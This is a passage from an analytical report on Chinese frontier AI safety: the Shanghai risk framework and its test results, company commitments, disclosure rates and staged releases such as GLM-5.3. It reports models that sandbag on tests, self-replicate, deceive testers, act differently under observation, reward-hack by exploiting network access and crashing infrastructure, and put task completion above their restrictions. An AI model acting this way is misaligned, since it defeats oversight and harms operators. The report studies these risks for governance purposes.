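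The mandatory agent standard will be the clearest test of whether version 3.0's most serious warnings lead to binding rules. Some of them will if the standard requires developers to check whether an agent resists shutdown or behaves differently under observation. A standard that covers only identities, permissions and logs will still prevent accidents, but a company could comply without finding out whether its model deceives testers. Even a strict agent standard might not cover a chatbot that explains how to make a pathogen, because the chatbot only has to answer a question, not act as an agent.

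## The Shanghai framework and safety research at universities

TC260's framework does not specify a test result at which a developer must stop. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI proposed a way to set such limits in their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published to coincide with the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The framework grades models by the harm they could make possible and specifies when developers should hold them back. Like TC260's framework, it is voluntary. The laboratory also used it to test 18 Chinese and Western models.

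### Domains, lines and zones

AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, the project's web page, divides severe risks into four domains according to where the threat comes from:

- Misuse starts with an outsider who deliberately uses a model to cause harm.
- Loss of control starts with a model's tendency to undermine human control. The domain also includes a slower, passive form, in which human oversight gradually shrinks.
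- Accidents start with an operator's error or a model's misjudgement. They are most dangerous in critical infrastructure, where one failure can set off others.
- Systemic risks arise when AI comes into wide use and existing institutions cannot cope, even if no single model is dangerous.

The framework sets two thresholds for each risk. The red line is an outcome that nobody should accept. The yellow line is an early warning, and describes a concrete threat scenario that could lead to that outcome.

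An analyst writes such a scenario by combining three factors. The deployment environment (E) is the setting in which the model runs, including any controls on its use. The threat source (T) is whoever or whatever could start the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or the model itself. The enabling capability (C) is what the model can do without extra safeguards. Analysts pay most attention to "bottleneck" abilities, which do most to determine whether the harm is possible.

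The result places the model in one of three zones.

| Zone | Meaning | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Manageable risk | Deploys the model as usual and keeps monitoring it |
| Yellow | The model has crossed an early-warning line | Strengthens safeguards and limits deployment |
| Red | The model has crossed a line for unacceptable harm | Suspends development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk |

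A yellow line works much like OpenAI's High threshold, but the red zone is stricter than OpenAI's Critical level because the developer has to stop rather than continue while adding safeguards.

### One biological risk, step by step

Suppose a company has trained a model that is good at laboratory biology and wants to offer it through a chat service. The six stages in this invented example come from the framework.

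1. **Identification.** The company reviews the evidence with outside biologists. They decide that the main danger is misuse, because someone might use the model to make a pathogen.
2. **Thresholds.** The red line is a model that enables a small group without specialist training to produce a dangerous pathogen. The yellow line is a model that can reliably tell a novice why a laboratory procedure has failed, since failed experiments are one of the things that stop novices.
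3. **Analysis.** Testers give the model 100 procedures with hidden mistakes. It finds 70 of the mistakes, compared with 40 for the company's previous model. They also consider who could reach the chat service and what the company could see of their activity.
4. **Evaluation.** The biologists conclude that the model has crossed the yellow line. They think a novice would still fail at later steps, so they place the model in the yellow zone and not the red.
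5. **Mitigation.** The company checks the identity of users who want help with advanced biology, and filters questions and answers. Testers then try to get round these measures. The company repeats the cycle until the remaining risk is acceptable.
6. **Governance.** A risk committee approves a launch to verified users only. Staff watch for misuse, and the next version of the model goes through the whole procedure again.

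The decision at the fourth stage is hard because no formula converts a score of 70 mistakes out of 100 into a zone. Two groups of experts could therefore put the same score in different zones. The company also chooses the experts, so it largely judges its own results, as developers do under Western frameworks.

### What the laboratory found in 18 models

Shanghai AI Lab's own tests avoid part of that problem, because the lab assessed other organisations' models and tested Chinese and Western ones in the same way. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers eight Chinese models, all from Alibaba or DeepSeek, and ten from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the French company Mistral. Thirteen of the 18 had open weights. The researchers included large and small models, old and new versions, and ordinary and reasoning models to see whether any of these differences affected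 risk.

The researchers first measured general ability with 12 benchmarks. On GAIA, which tests whether a model can carry out tasks with tools, scores ranged from 4.9 for the smallest Llama to 61.2 for OpenAI's o4-mini, so some of the models were probably too weak to be dangerous agents. They then tested seven areas of risk and rated each experiment with one to six filled circles, where one or two meant green, three or four yellow, and five or six red.

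| Area | What the model had to do, or might do | Circles | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Break into a server and find a hidden piece of text | 2 | Green |
| Cyber offence | Analyse a vulnerability and write a working attack | 2 | Green |
| Biology | Find errors in laboratory procedures | 2 | Green |
| Biology | Answer or refuse questions on hazardous biology | 3 | Yellow |
| Chemistry | Answer or refuse questions on hazardous chemistry | 3 | Yellow |
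| Persuasion | Shift the opinions of people or other models | 3 | Yellow |
| Scheming | Make statements it believes to be false when under pressure | 2 | Green |
| Scheming | Do worse on purpose in a test | 3 | Yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Secretly pursue a different goal from the one assigned | 1 | Green |
| Self-replication | Copy itself, with its weights and software, to other machines | 4 | Yellow |
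| Collusion | Commit fraud together with other agents | None | Not rated |

No model crossed a red line. Self-replication came closest, but its four circles seem to reflect the worst performers, since most models stayed in the green zone and only some reasoning models reached the yellow. Persuasion was a more widespread problem, with most models in the yellow zone.

The biology result is the least certain. Shanghai AI Lab could not rule out that most of the models belonged in the yellow zone, and wanted more detailed study of the threats before drawing a firmer conclusion. One difficulty is that the tests of hazardous knowledge measured both what a model knew and whether it refused to answer, so a model with dangerous knowledge could appear safer if it often refused.

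The laboratory's choice of models also limits the overall verdict. It tested o4-mini but not o3, which was then ahead of every Chinese model, and it included nothing from Moonshot, Z.ai or ByteDance. Testing ended on 10 July 2025. Chinese developers have since released far stronger models, so the green marks for cyberattacks are weak evidence about Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3.

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), an update published in February, reassesses five areas of risk: cyber offence, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. It uses harder cyberattack scenarios and has newer models try to persuade one another. It also examines "mis-evolution", in which an agent goes wrong as it adds to its own memory and tools, and it proposes and tests ways to reduce these risks that developers can use. The five areas do not include biology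 and chemistry, which the first report had left unresolved.

### The 45-degree principle

Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety should improve at the same pace as capability. The laboratory calls this principle the "AI-45° Law" because equal progress on both would follow a 45-degree line on a graph of safety against capability. Its safety group is called AI45Lab.

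In the first test report, newly released models had gradually lower safety scores on cyber offence, persuasion and collusion even as they became more capable, whereas the principle requires safety to rise with capability.

The principle is a much less precise measurement than its name suggests. Capability and safety have no common unit, so the slope of the line depends on how an analyst scales each score. A developer could also raise a model's average safety score by making it more honest, even as it became more useful for cyberattacks. The zones handle this better because they apply to each risk separately, so a good result on honesty cannot cancel out a bad one on weapons.

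### A version for open weights

The two organisations released version 2.0 of the framework in July 2026. It sets red lines for cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, large-scale persuasion and loss of control. But its main safeguards in the yellow zone are identity checks on users, filters on the developer's service and control over where the model runs, none of which works once the model's weights are public.

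In November, Concordia AI and Z.ai addressed this problem with the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which adapts each of the six stages to open-weight models. Five of the eight contributors work at Concordia AI and three at Z.ai.

Their main change is to treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because more people can misuse it and nobody can revoke their access. Testers should also fine-tune the model for harmful tasks themselves, so that they assess the most dangerous version a well-resourced attacker could make from the weights.

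In the biology example, the company could no longer count on its filters or identity checks. Its testers would have to remove the model's refusals and train it further on biology before testing it again. Full release would be acceptable only if the altered model was still in the green zone. If it was in the yellow zone, the model could go to approved researchers, or stay on the company's own service while the company decided whether to release the weights. If it was in the red zone, the company would suspend the release.

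Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as an example of a yellow-zone approach. Z.ai first released the model to security partners, then widened access, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This shows that a Chinese company can delay an open release for safety reasons. However, the framework came out three months after the launch announcement, so it cannot have prompted Z.ai's approach.

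The new framework also adds a fourth factor, societal resilience (R), which is a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. A model crosses the threshold when E, T and C together exceed what R can absorb. The same model might therefore be acceptable in a country whose DNA suppliers screen every order and unacceptable in one where they don't. This makes sense for a service offered in a single country, but model weights spread everywhere, and the framework does not explain whose resilience a developer should use. The most cautious choice would be the resilience of the least prepared country the weights could reach.

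The framework bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. Models ahead of these need outside audits and the most intensive checks, models level with them need standard tests, and models well below them need only lighter measures. This spares small developers needless work, and a model that adds nothing to what people can already get adds little risk. But a company that always stays some months behind could argue for lighter checks every time, even as its models became dangerous in absolute terms. Tse and colleagues partly anticipate this by warning that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, and they ask developers to review the trend periodically.

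There is no public sign that any company has adopted the Shanghai framework or its version for open weights. That includes Z.ai, whose staff helped write the open-weights version. A Tsinghua University web page lists the 2025 test report under Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) and describes it as adopted by "international AI safety institutions", but does not name them. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the earlier Seoul commitments had fulfilled them.

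### The Association and the research groups

China has no single national institute that tests advanced models as Britain's AI Security Institute does. Its closest counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a group of existing organisations launched in February 2025. According to Concordia AI, the founding members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT, a state research institute that tests models. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that the Association hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in July 2025.

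The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found no apparent role for the Association in testing models. Companies have no reason to consult it before launching one. The Association gives foreign governments and scientists a Chinese counterpart, and gives Chinese researchers a platform.

Zhou gained a more direct route to influence in March 2026, when TC260 set up a working group on AI safety and made him its chair, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. At the first meeting he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and suggested that countries might recognise each other's test results. The group could turn ideas from the Shanghai framework into national standards, which companies would find harder to ignore. But TC260's six priorities for the year were mostly more immediate problems, such as agents, data security and chatbots that imitate people, and none was about biological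 or chemical weapons.

Concordia AI counted a few Chinese papers a month on frontier safety in 2023, nearly 15 a month in a May 2024 report, and 50 to 60 a month by mid-2026. The 2024 report identified 11 key research groups. It also found that earlier work had concentrated on toxicity, bias and content security, but that researchers were testing models more for power-seeking and for help with chemical or biological weapons. Work on interpreting the inner workings of large models was scarcer. The growth doesn't show that safety takes a larger share of Chinese research, because papers on AI of every kind multiplied over the same years.

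New institutions have also appeared, including a safety hub at Tsinghua in 2026, but they can make the field look larger than it is because researchers can belong to several at once. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for frontier risks, lists five Beijing organisations as affiliations. Most of its authors belong to at least three of them, and Yi Zeng, the last author, belongs to all five.

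Three papers show what researchers have learned about open models:

- Jingwei Yi of the University of Science and Technology of China and colleagues (2024) studied how attackers can undo a model's safety training. An attacker needs harmful examples for this, and Yi's group found that the safety-trained model can be prompted to write them itself.
- Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Peking University researchers, looked at developers' rules against harmful uses. When people modified a model and uploaded the new version, the rules did not reliably go with it.
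- Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, of Tongji University's law school, compared American and European regulation of open models with China's. They found that China had no adequate way to assess such models' risks or track their spread. They proposed a permanent assessment centre and three levels of control, based on how capable a model was and how far it could spread.

Together, the first two papers suggest that neither technical safeguards nor licence terms are reliable after release, so the decision to release matters most. Liao and Zhang did not think open models urgently needed regulation yet, but warned that this could change quickly if capabilities jumped.

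### Scientists and officials

SemiAnalysis reviewed 102 Chinese expert and official texts and found that scientists discussed frontier risks far more than officials did. For example, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua said in a lecture published in March 2026 that the threat of AI misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had risen from "low" to "medium", and that deception by models was becoming more prominent.

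Comparing official texts with scientists' statements is informative, but it can't show how worried officials are in private. Official texts also have to cover subjects from jobs to copyright, while a scientist can devote a whole lecture to loss of control. The two groups also overlap. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* names Zhou and Huang Tiejun, who heads the Beijing Academy, among the scientists most vocal about safety, and both run state-backed laboratories. Zhou now also helps write the state's standards. Scientists' ideas can reach official documents this way, as some already have in TC260's framework, but they don't necessarily become duties for companies.

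### Why companies have been slow to use the research

Companies have little legal reason to run the laboratory's tests, and the filing system already requires them to do plenty of other testing. In ChinaTalk's *China’s Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan said that companies spend the overwhelming majority of their compliance time on political and social content. A safety team that has to update its test questions every month will naturally put that work first.

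A lack of money also limits safety work, particularly outside companies and the state. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* argues that independent safety work in China has almost no funding. China has 539 billionaires, by Forbes' count, but its charity law requires charities to accept government supervision and favours services that the state approves. Graduates who care about AI risk can find few full-time jobs in the field. With few independent groups, there are fewer people to turn research papers into tools that companies can use, or to check whether companies use those tools properly.

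Ignorance is a weaker explanation. Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* reports a conversation with a researcher who trains agents at a Chinese laboratory, who said the team took some of its cues on safety from Western organisations such as METR. One conversation can't show how common this is, but it suggests that a company might learn about frontier risks from abroad and follow practices similar to the Shanghai framework's without citing it.

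The framework may also have been a poor fit. Until November 2026, the remedies it offered developers of open models stopped working once a model was released. The version for open weights is harder to follow, because a company would have to build the most dangerous form of its own model to test it, and then perhaps withhold the weights while competitors published theirs. Companies have had only weeks to consider this version, so its lack of adopters is less significant than the original framework's.

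The response to OpenClaw, a popular AI agent program, suggests that Chinese research can reach practice quickly when the danger is immediate. As the program spread in early 2026, researchers from CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University disclosed a vulnerability and supplied a patch. Tsinghua and the financial technology company Ant Group produced a security framework, and TC260 drafted a guide to installing and using the program safely, according to Concordia AI. Users could see the problem, and cloud companies had customers to protect. By contrast, a company whose tests show that its model could help make a pathogen mainly gains a reason to delay the launch.

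## What companies have promised and what they publish

At least seven of China's nine best-known developers have signed public promises on AI safety, but they seldom publish test results that would let outsiders check whether those promises are kept. Some took more concrete steps in the second half of 2026. Z.ai held back a model's weights while it tested the model, Moonshot removed hacking material from its training data, and ByteDance set up a department whose duties include catastrophic risks.

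### The Seoul and Chinese commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the May 2024 Seoul summit focus on dangerous capabilities. Signatories had until February 2025 to set red lines for severe risks and decide what they would do if a model reached one. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the organisers approached several Chinese companies before the summit, but only Z.ai signed there. Accounts that mention several Chinese signatories, such as AI Frontiers', would have to be counting companies that joined later.

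Z.ai highlighted in its investor prospectus that it had signed the commitments. Yet *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (Inferential Gap, 2026) cites a tracker that found no evidence by the deadline that Z.ai had acted in any of their five main areas. As of July 2026, Z.ai still had not published a frontier safety framework.

In December 2024, CAICT announced the Chinese promises, which came from the China AI Industry Alliance (2024), a consortium guided by the industry ministry. Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired them, because some of the wording is identical. The two texts differ most on thresholds.

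| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Red lines for severe risks, with steps to take if a model reaches one | "Realistic safety risk baselines", with no set response |
| Testing | Hostile testing to find severe threats | Hostile testing before each release or update, with priority for reasoning and for fields such as healthcare, finance and law |
| Transparency | Openness about what models can and can't do | The same, plus disclosure of safety measures and warnings to the public about risks |
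| Data and infrastructure | Less detailed | Protection against poisoned training data, encryption, and regular attempts to break into the company's own systems |
| Open-source releases | No specific provision | "Appropriate safety measures" |

The Chinese text also requires a safety team and a leader responsible for it. Companies promise to "vigorously advance" frontier safety research, but the text's examples are bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. It doesn't mention weapons, so a company could keep every promise without checking whether its model could help someone make a pathogen. The text also doesn't require companies to publish their test results. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive at a time when the government, after its earlier crackdown on technology companies, wanted to show that it welcomed AI.

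Seventeen companies signed at first, including Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax and ByteDance's cloud subsidiary, Volcano Engine. Moonshot and StepFun were not among them. The promises are voluntary, but they may still matter. Singer points out that an earlier pledge from the same alliance laid the groundwork for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

In July 2025, seven months after signing the commitments, DeepSeek and other large companies disclosed through CAICT how they had carried them out, but gave outsiders little to check. Inferential Gap concluded in May 2026 that the signatories, by then more than 20, had not publicly detailed how they were meeting their commitments.

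Western signatories have published more, but they have also taken back some of what they promised. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a red line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Reviewers could notice these changes because the frameworks were public, whereas nobody outside Z.ai or DeepSeek would know if the company relaxed an internal limit.

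### Three counts of published results

The most thorough count comes from SemiAnalysis, which reviewed 857 models that the nine developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis found safety results for 31 of them, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine of those 31, or 1.1% of all 857 models, had results by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The other 13 presumably came with some safety information, but not a result for the specific model.

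Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) describes how SemiAnalysis searched the model cards, launch notes and technical reports of 741 product models and 116 research models. SemiAnalysis looked for a number or a substantive finding about matters such as harmful output, jailbreaks, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. It did not count a bare statement that the developer had tested the model, and it did not apply a flagship model's result to its smaller versions.

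Two other counts used different units, the first documents and the second companies. Inferential Gap's May 2026 review covered the latest technical document from each of what it describes as eight leading developers, though it lists only seven documents. None contained safety results. ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다* reports that nine of the 13 developers in Concordia AI's 2025 survey had published technical reports and three had included specific safety results.

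| Who counted | What they counted | With safety results |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 857 releases, 2021 to September 2026 | 31 (3.6%) |
| Concordia AI | 13 companies, May 2024 to June 2025 | 3 (23%) |
| Inferential Gap | Latest documents of leading developers, May 2026 | 0 |

The counts disagree mainly because they use different units. Suppose a developer publishes a report with safety results for its flagship model and releases nine smaller versions without any. A few months later, it launches a new model with only a blog post. SemiAnalysis would count one release out of 11, or 9%. Concordia AI would count the developer as publishing safety results. Inferential Gap would look only at the blog post and find no safety results.

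Each method can mislead. Counting every release understates disclosure for the models that matter most, because it includes small variants of tested models, which add little risk of their own. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies by their percentages, since companies name and number versions differently. Counting companies overstates disclosure, since a company can be counted for years because of one old report. The third method captures current practice best, but five of the seven documents were launch blog posts, in which a developer advertises a model and has little reason to discuss its dangers.

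The counts agree on dangerous capabilities, where their different units matter much less. Concordia AI found no published results on whether models could help with chemical or biological weapons, or on loss of control. More than a year later, SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. The safety results Chinese companies publish therefore mostly cover other topics, such as harmful answers and resistance to jailbreaks.

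SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major models, but the American percentage might also be low if every small and experimental model were counted. The 3.6% figure is therefore better evidence of what Chinese developers usually do than of how they compare with American ones.

### Testing without publishing

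A company may have run a test without publishing the result. SemiAnalysis said so itself, and there is plenty of evidence of unpublished testing in China.

ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes the safety assessment that a company files with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) as a document of more than 100 pages. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the process can involve a database of 20,000 to 70,000 test questions. Most of these questions concern content security. The public sees only the name of the approved service, but even if the CAC published the documents, readers would probably learn little from them about weapons or loss of control.

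CAICT also tests models and works with the industry alliance to get companies to take part. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT's tests have found high risks in Chinese models, but that most of the published results are anonymous. In July 2025, for example, CAICT released evaluations of 15 models from three companies, including two from DeepSeek. Anonymity may make companies more willing to take part, but it also means customers can't tell from the results which models have serious weaknesses.

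The companies describe their safety work in general terms. DeepSeek says that it assesses safety, attacks its own models to find weaknesses, and is developing internal systems for managing risk. Tencent has a safety framework covering data, algorithms and operations, and Alibaba's principles for Qwen include reliability, privacy and human oversight, according to Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*. None of these descriptions includes results that can be compared across companies, or a level of danger at which the company would hold back a model.

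Technical papers sometimes reveal more. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* cites a figure in DeepSeek's papers showing that jailbreaks succeeded against its model up to three times as often as against comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek said an additional risk control system on its service dealt with the problem. Critics quickly used this useful disclosure against the company.

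Chinese developers also write fairly openly about "reward hacking", in which an agent finds an unintended way to score well on a task. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville found papers describing agents that exploited network access their test environments allowed, and in some cases crashed the company's own infrastructure. None of the papers described an agent escaping from a properly secured environment or attacking another organisation. Alibaba's Qwen team concluded in June 2026 that reward hacking was an inevitable result of continued training towards an imperfect goal. Developers have a practical reason to publish such work, because an agent that cheats during training is also a worse product, but that reason does not apply to publishing how much a model knows about pathogens.

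The public might not hear of a serious incident at a Chinese company, because rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Colville notes that American law has no comprehensive requirement for public disclosure either, although OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed several incidents involving their agents.

Private testing can protect people if the company acts on what it finds. But nobody outside the company can tell whether the testers drew out the model's full ability, or whether managers ignored a bad result. This matters especially for open-weight models, because people who run them on their own need to know what to guard against.

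### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, has tried to compare developers directly. For the July 2026 edition of its index, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected the evidence from public documents, benchmarks and a survey of the companies, and averaged the experts' grades on a scale from F (0) to A+ (4.3).

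| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | July 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did better, with scores between 2.01 and 2.66, but none got more than a C+. The Chinese companies are well behind these three and roughly level with the other Western developers. Small differences among the lowest scores mean little. For example, xAI scored 0.65, just short of the 0.7 needed for a D−.

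One objection, which is partly right, is that the index rewards forms of disclosure that are common in the West. Its indicators on voluntary commitments cover the G7's reporting process, the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments and replies to the institute's own survey, but not the Chinese industry commitments. Of the three Chinese companies, only Z.ai answered the survey. The experts also cannot read safety assessments that companies send to the CAC in confidence.

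This cannot explain most of the low grades, though. Mistral, a French company, came last. The experts did consider the Chinese context, and wrote that the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely reflected the country's regulation rather than their own leadership on safety. One of the seven experts, Yi Zeng, heads a safety institute in Beijing.

The grades for each area also suggest that companies can earn credit on the index for safety work that doesn't depend on Western reporting. In "current harms", which relies partly on benchmarks of how models behave, Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C−, ahead of Meta's D− and the Fs for xAI and Mistral. All three Chinese companies got an F for risk assessment, which covers dangerous-capability evaluations and outside testing before release. An F there doesn't show whether a company ran no tests or kept them secret. The missing safety frameworks are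 a clearer failing, because a company anywhere can write down which results would make it stop.

The institute advised the Chinese companies to publish a framework, set up a whistleblowing channel and do more than follow regulation. The experts wrote that leaving the most extreme risks entirely to the government amounted to "complete passivity". They credited Z.ai with being more open than its Chinese peers and Alibaba with disclosing more about its models' tendency to misbehave. The institute considered evidence only up to 3 June 2026, before most of the steps described below.

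### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and warned that it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would delay releasing its weights. Z.ai called this ability "emergent", although it had trained the model to find vulnerabilities. It said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws in real software, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, according to Axios. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that much of the internet runs on. GLM-5.3 was better than GLM-5.2 at turning flaws into working attacks, but well behind Anthropic's Mythos.

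Inferential Gap sets out the planned release:

1. Customers of two of Z.ai's coding products could use the model at once. Z.ai ran it on its own service, where a classifier and a system that monitored the model's reasoning looked for harmful cyber activity.
2. Selected security partners would test the model in controlled settings. Z.ai did not name them, but said it had been working with several security teams in China.
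3. Other developers would then get access through an interface for their own software.
4. Z.ai would publish the weights once it had finished its safety evaluations and hostile testing, which its announcement put at two weeks after launch.

Paying customers could use GLM-5.3 from the first day, even though press reports emphasised the restricted access for partners. Z.ai initially withheld the weights, which would have let users run the model without the company's monitoring. It published them before the end of August, after carrying out security reviews and alerting organisations to flaws in their systems, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

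To the newsletter's knowledge, no Chinese developer had explicitly staged a release for safety reasons before. Moonshot had published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the model as a service, apparently for technical reasons. Z.ai planned to wait only three days longer, but it used the time differently. Two weeks is enough to warn the maintainers of important software, but probably too short for them to fix hundreds of serious flaws and distribute the patches.

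Z.ai also announced the date before it knew its test results. If the tests had gone badly, waiting longer would have meant breaking a public promise to customers. The American company Thinking Machines Lab is more cautious. Its models move to the next stage only if the evidence supports it, and may never reach open release.

Z.ai relied on "deep safety alignment" for downloaded copies. This is further training meant to make the model refuse to help with attacks while still helping with defence and education. Z.ai admitted that no developer could control every later modification or use. It did not say whether, before release, its testers had tried to remove the refusals as an attacker would.

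Z.ai published benchmark scores and a list of the vulnerabilities its models had found, and launched a service that scans open-source projects for flaws. It later took the list down. Colville reports that Z.ai now says on its website that it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. Chinese rules govern how companies disclose such flaws, so Z.ai was not entirely free to decide what to disclose. SemiAnalysis continued its review for at least two weeks after the model's weights came out and found no major Chinese model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

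### Tang Jie's letter

On 11 July, a month before the release, Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie told staff in an internal letter that the company planned to spend around 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) on mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in this field try to work out which calculations inside a neural network produce its behaviour. If they succeeded, they might be able to detect a model deceiving its testers even if its answers looked harmless. Sceptics argue that the field has produced few practical results so far.

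Tang wrote that stronger capabilities required stronger safety constraints, and that work on superintelligence had to advance alongside work on controlling it. In 2024 he and Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, had already attended international meetings of scientists on AI safety, and each had signed one of the meetings' statements.

The sum would be extraordinary for safety research anywhere, equal to more than a third of the roughly $4 billion Z.ai was raising from investors at the time. But the letter was also meant to persuade staff and shareholders to accept expensive long-term research after a volatile week for the company's shares. It gave only an order of magnitude and did not name the currency, which readers have taken to be yuan. Inferential Gap suggests watching whether Z.ai hires many interpretability researchers. Such hiring would be better evidence than the letter, since interpretability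 can also help a developer improve its models and a company could easily relabel ordinary research as safety work.

### ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot

ByteDance has made the clearest organisational change. In October 2026 its AI research unit, Seed, announced a separate department called Model-Alignment & Preparedness. The department's head, Yan Lin, reports directly to Seed's leader, Wu Yonghui, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险*. The department will write rules for models' behaviour, train models to follow them, build safety tests, and monitor risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. It will also work with outside evaluators.

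Chinese developers had mostly placed such work inside their general compliance operations, and Seed was reportedly the first leading Chinese laboratory to give it a separate department. The separation could keep content rules from displacing the work. However, the department is only partly new, because it took over ByteDance's existing responsible AI team and some of the staff who worked on chat models.

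Seed also began recruiting ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose and promised them computing power comparable to its frontier-model teams', according to The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. Because chips are scarce in China, keeping that promise would cost ByteDance more than the salaries. The department has yet to publish a threshold or results from a dangerous-capability test.

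DeepSeek still has not published a safety framework, and its measures are harder to see. For agents, it advises users to restrict permissions, isolate complex tasks and require a person's approval for important operations. This is sensible, but it leaves much of the work to whoever runs the agent. An October issue of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* also covered DeepSeek's methods for limiting reward hacking. According to Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety*, an outside assessment by the Chinese company Fangcun AI found DeepSeek's version 4.1 substantially safer than its predecessors, though the model sometimes prioritised finishing a task over its restrictions. A commentary from Tsinghua University's centre for international security (CISS) notes that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has recently emphasised safety evaluation in public.

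When Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had removed cyber-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning tasks while keeping general coding skills. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that the released model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these measures. The released model therefore failed 19.0% of the time, twice as often as the other version.

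This is one of the few cases in which a Chinese developer has published both a dangerous-capability result and the effect of a safeguard. It also shows that Moonshot had an internal cyber test. Unlike a filter on a chat service, a gap in a model's knowledge remains after release unless someone trains the model to fill it. But K3.1 Pro still outperformed its predecessor at hacking, evidently in large part because of its general programming skill. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that the model came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cyber benchmark.

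Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard is relative, so as closed American models improve, it allows Moonshot to release increasingly capable open models, regardless of the damage those models could do.

Other companies made similar changes in the same weeks. Tencent reduced the cyber abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Alibaba launched its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Ding and Anderson connect these decisions with draft rules from China's commerce ministry that would ban the export of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure or government networks. The draft came out about a week before Moonshot's announcement, too late to have prompted the filtering of K3.1 Pro's training data, though the company may have expected the rules. Alibaba's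 decision is harder to interpret, because keeping a flagship model closed also makes it easier to charge for.

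## What safety tests of Chinese models have found

Chinese, American and British testers agree that the best Chinese models trail the best American models in dangerous capabilities, and that attackers can usually get past the Chinese models' refusals. Attackers have also got past some American models' refusals with little effort. Evidence on how models behave when they work on their own is much more limited, partly because models often detect that they are being tested.

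### Ability, refusal and behaviour

Safety tests measure three things that news reports often conflate: what a model can do, whether it refuses harmful requests, and whether it stays within its instructions when carrying out a task alone. Refusal tests use either direct requests or attempts to bypass the model's training.

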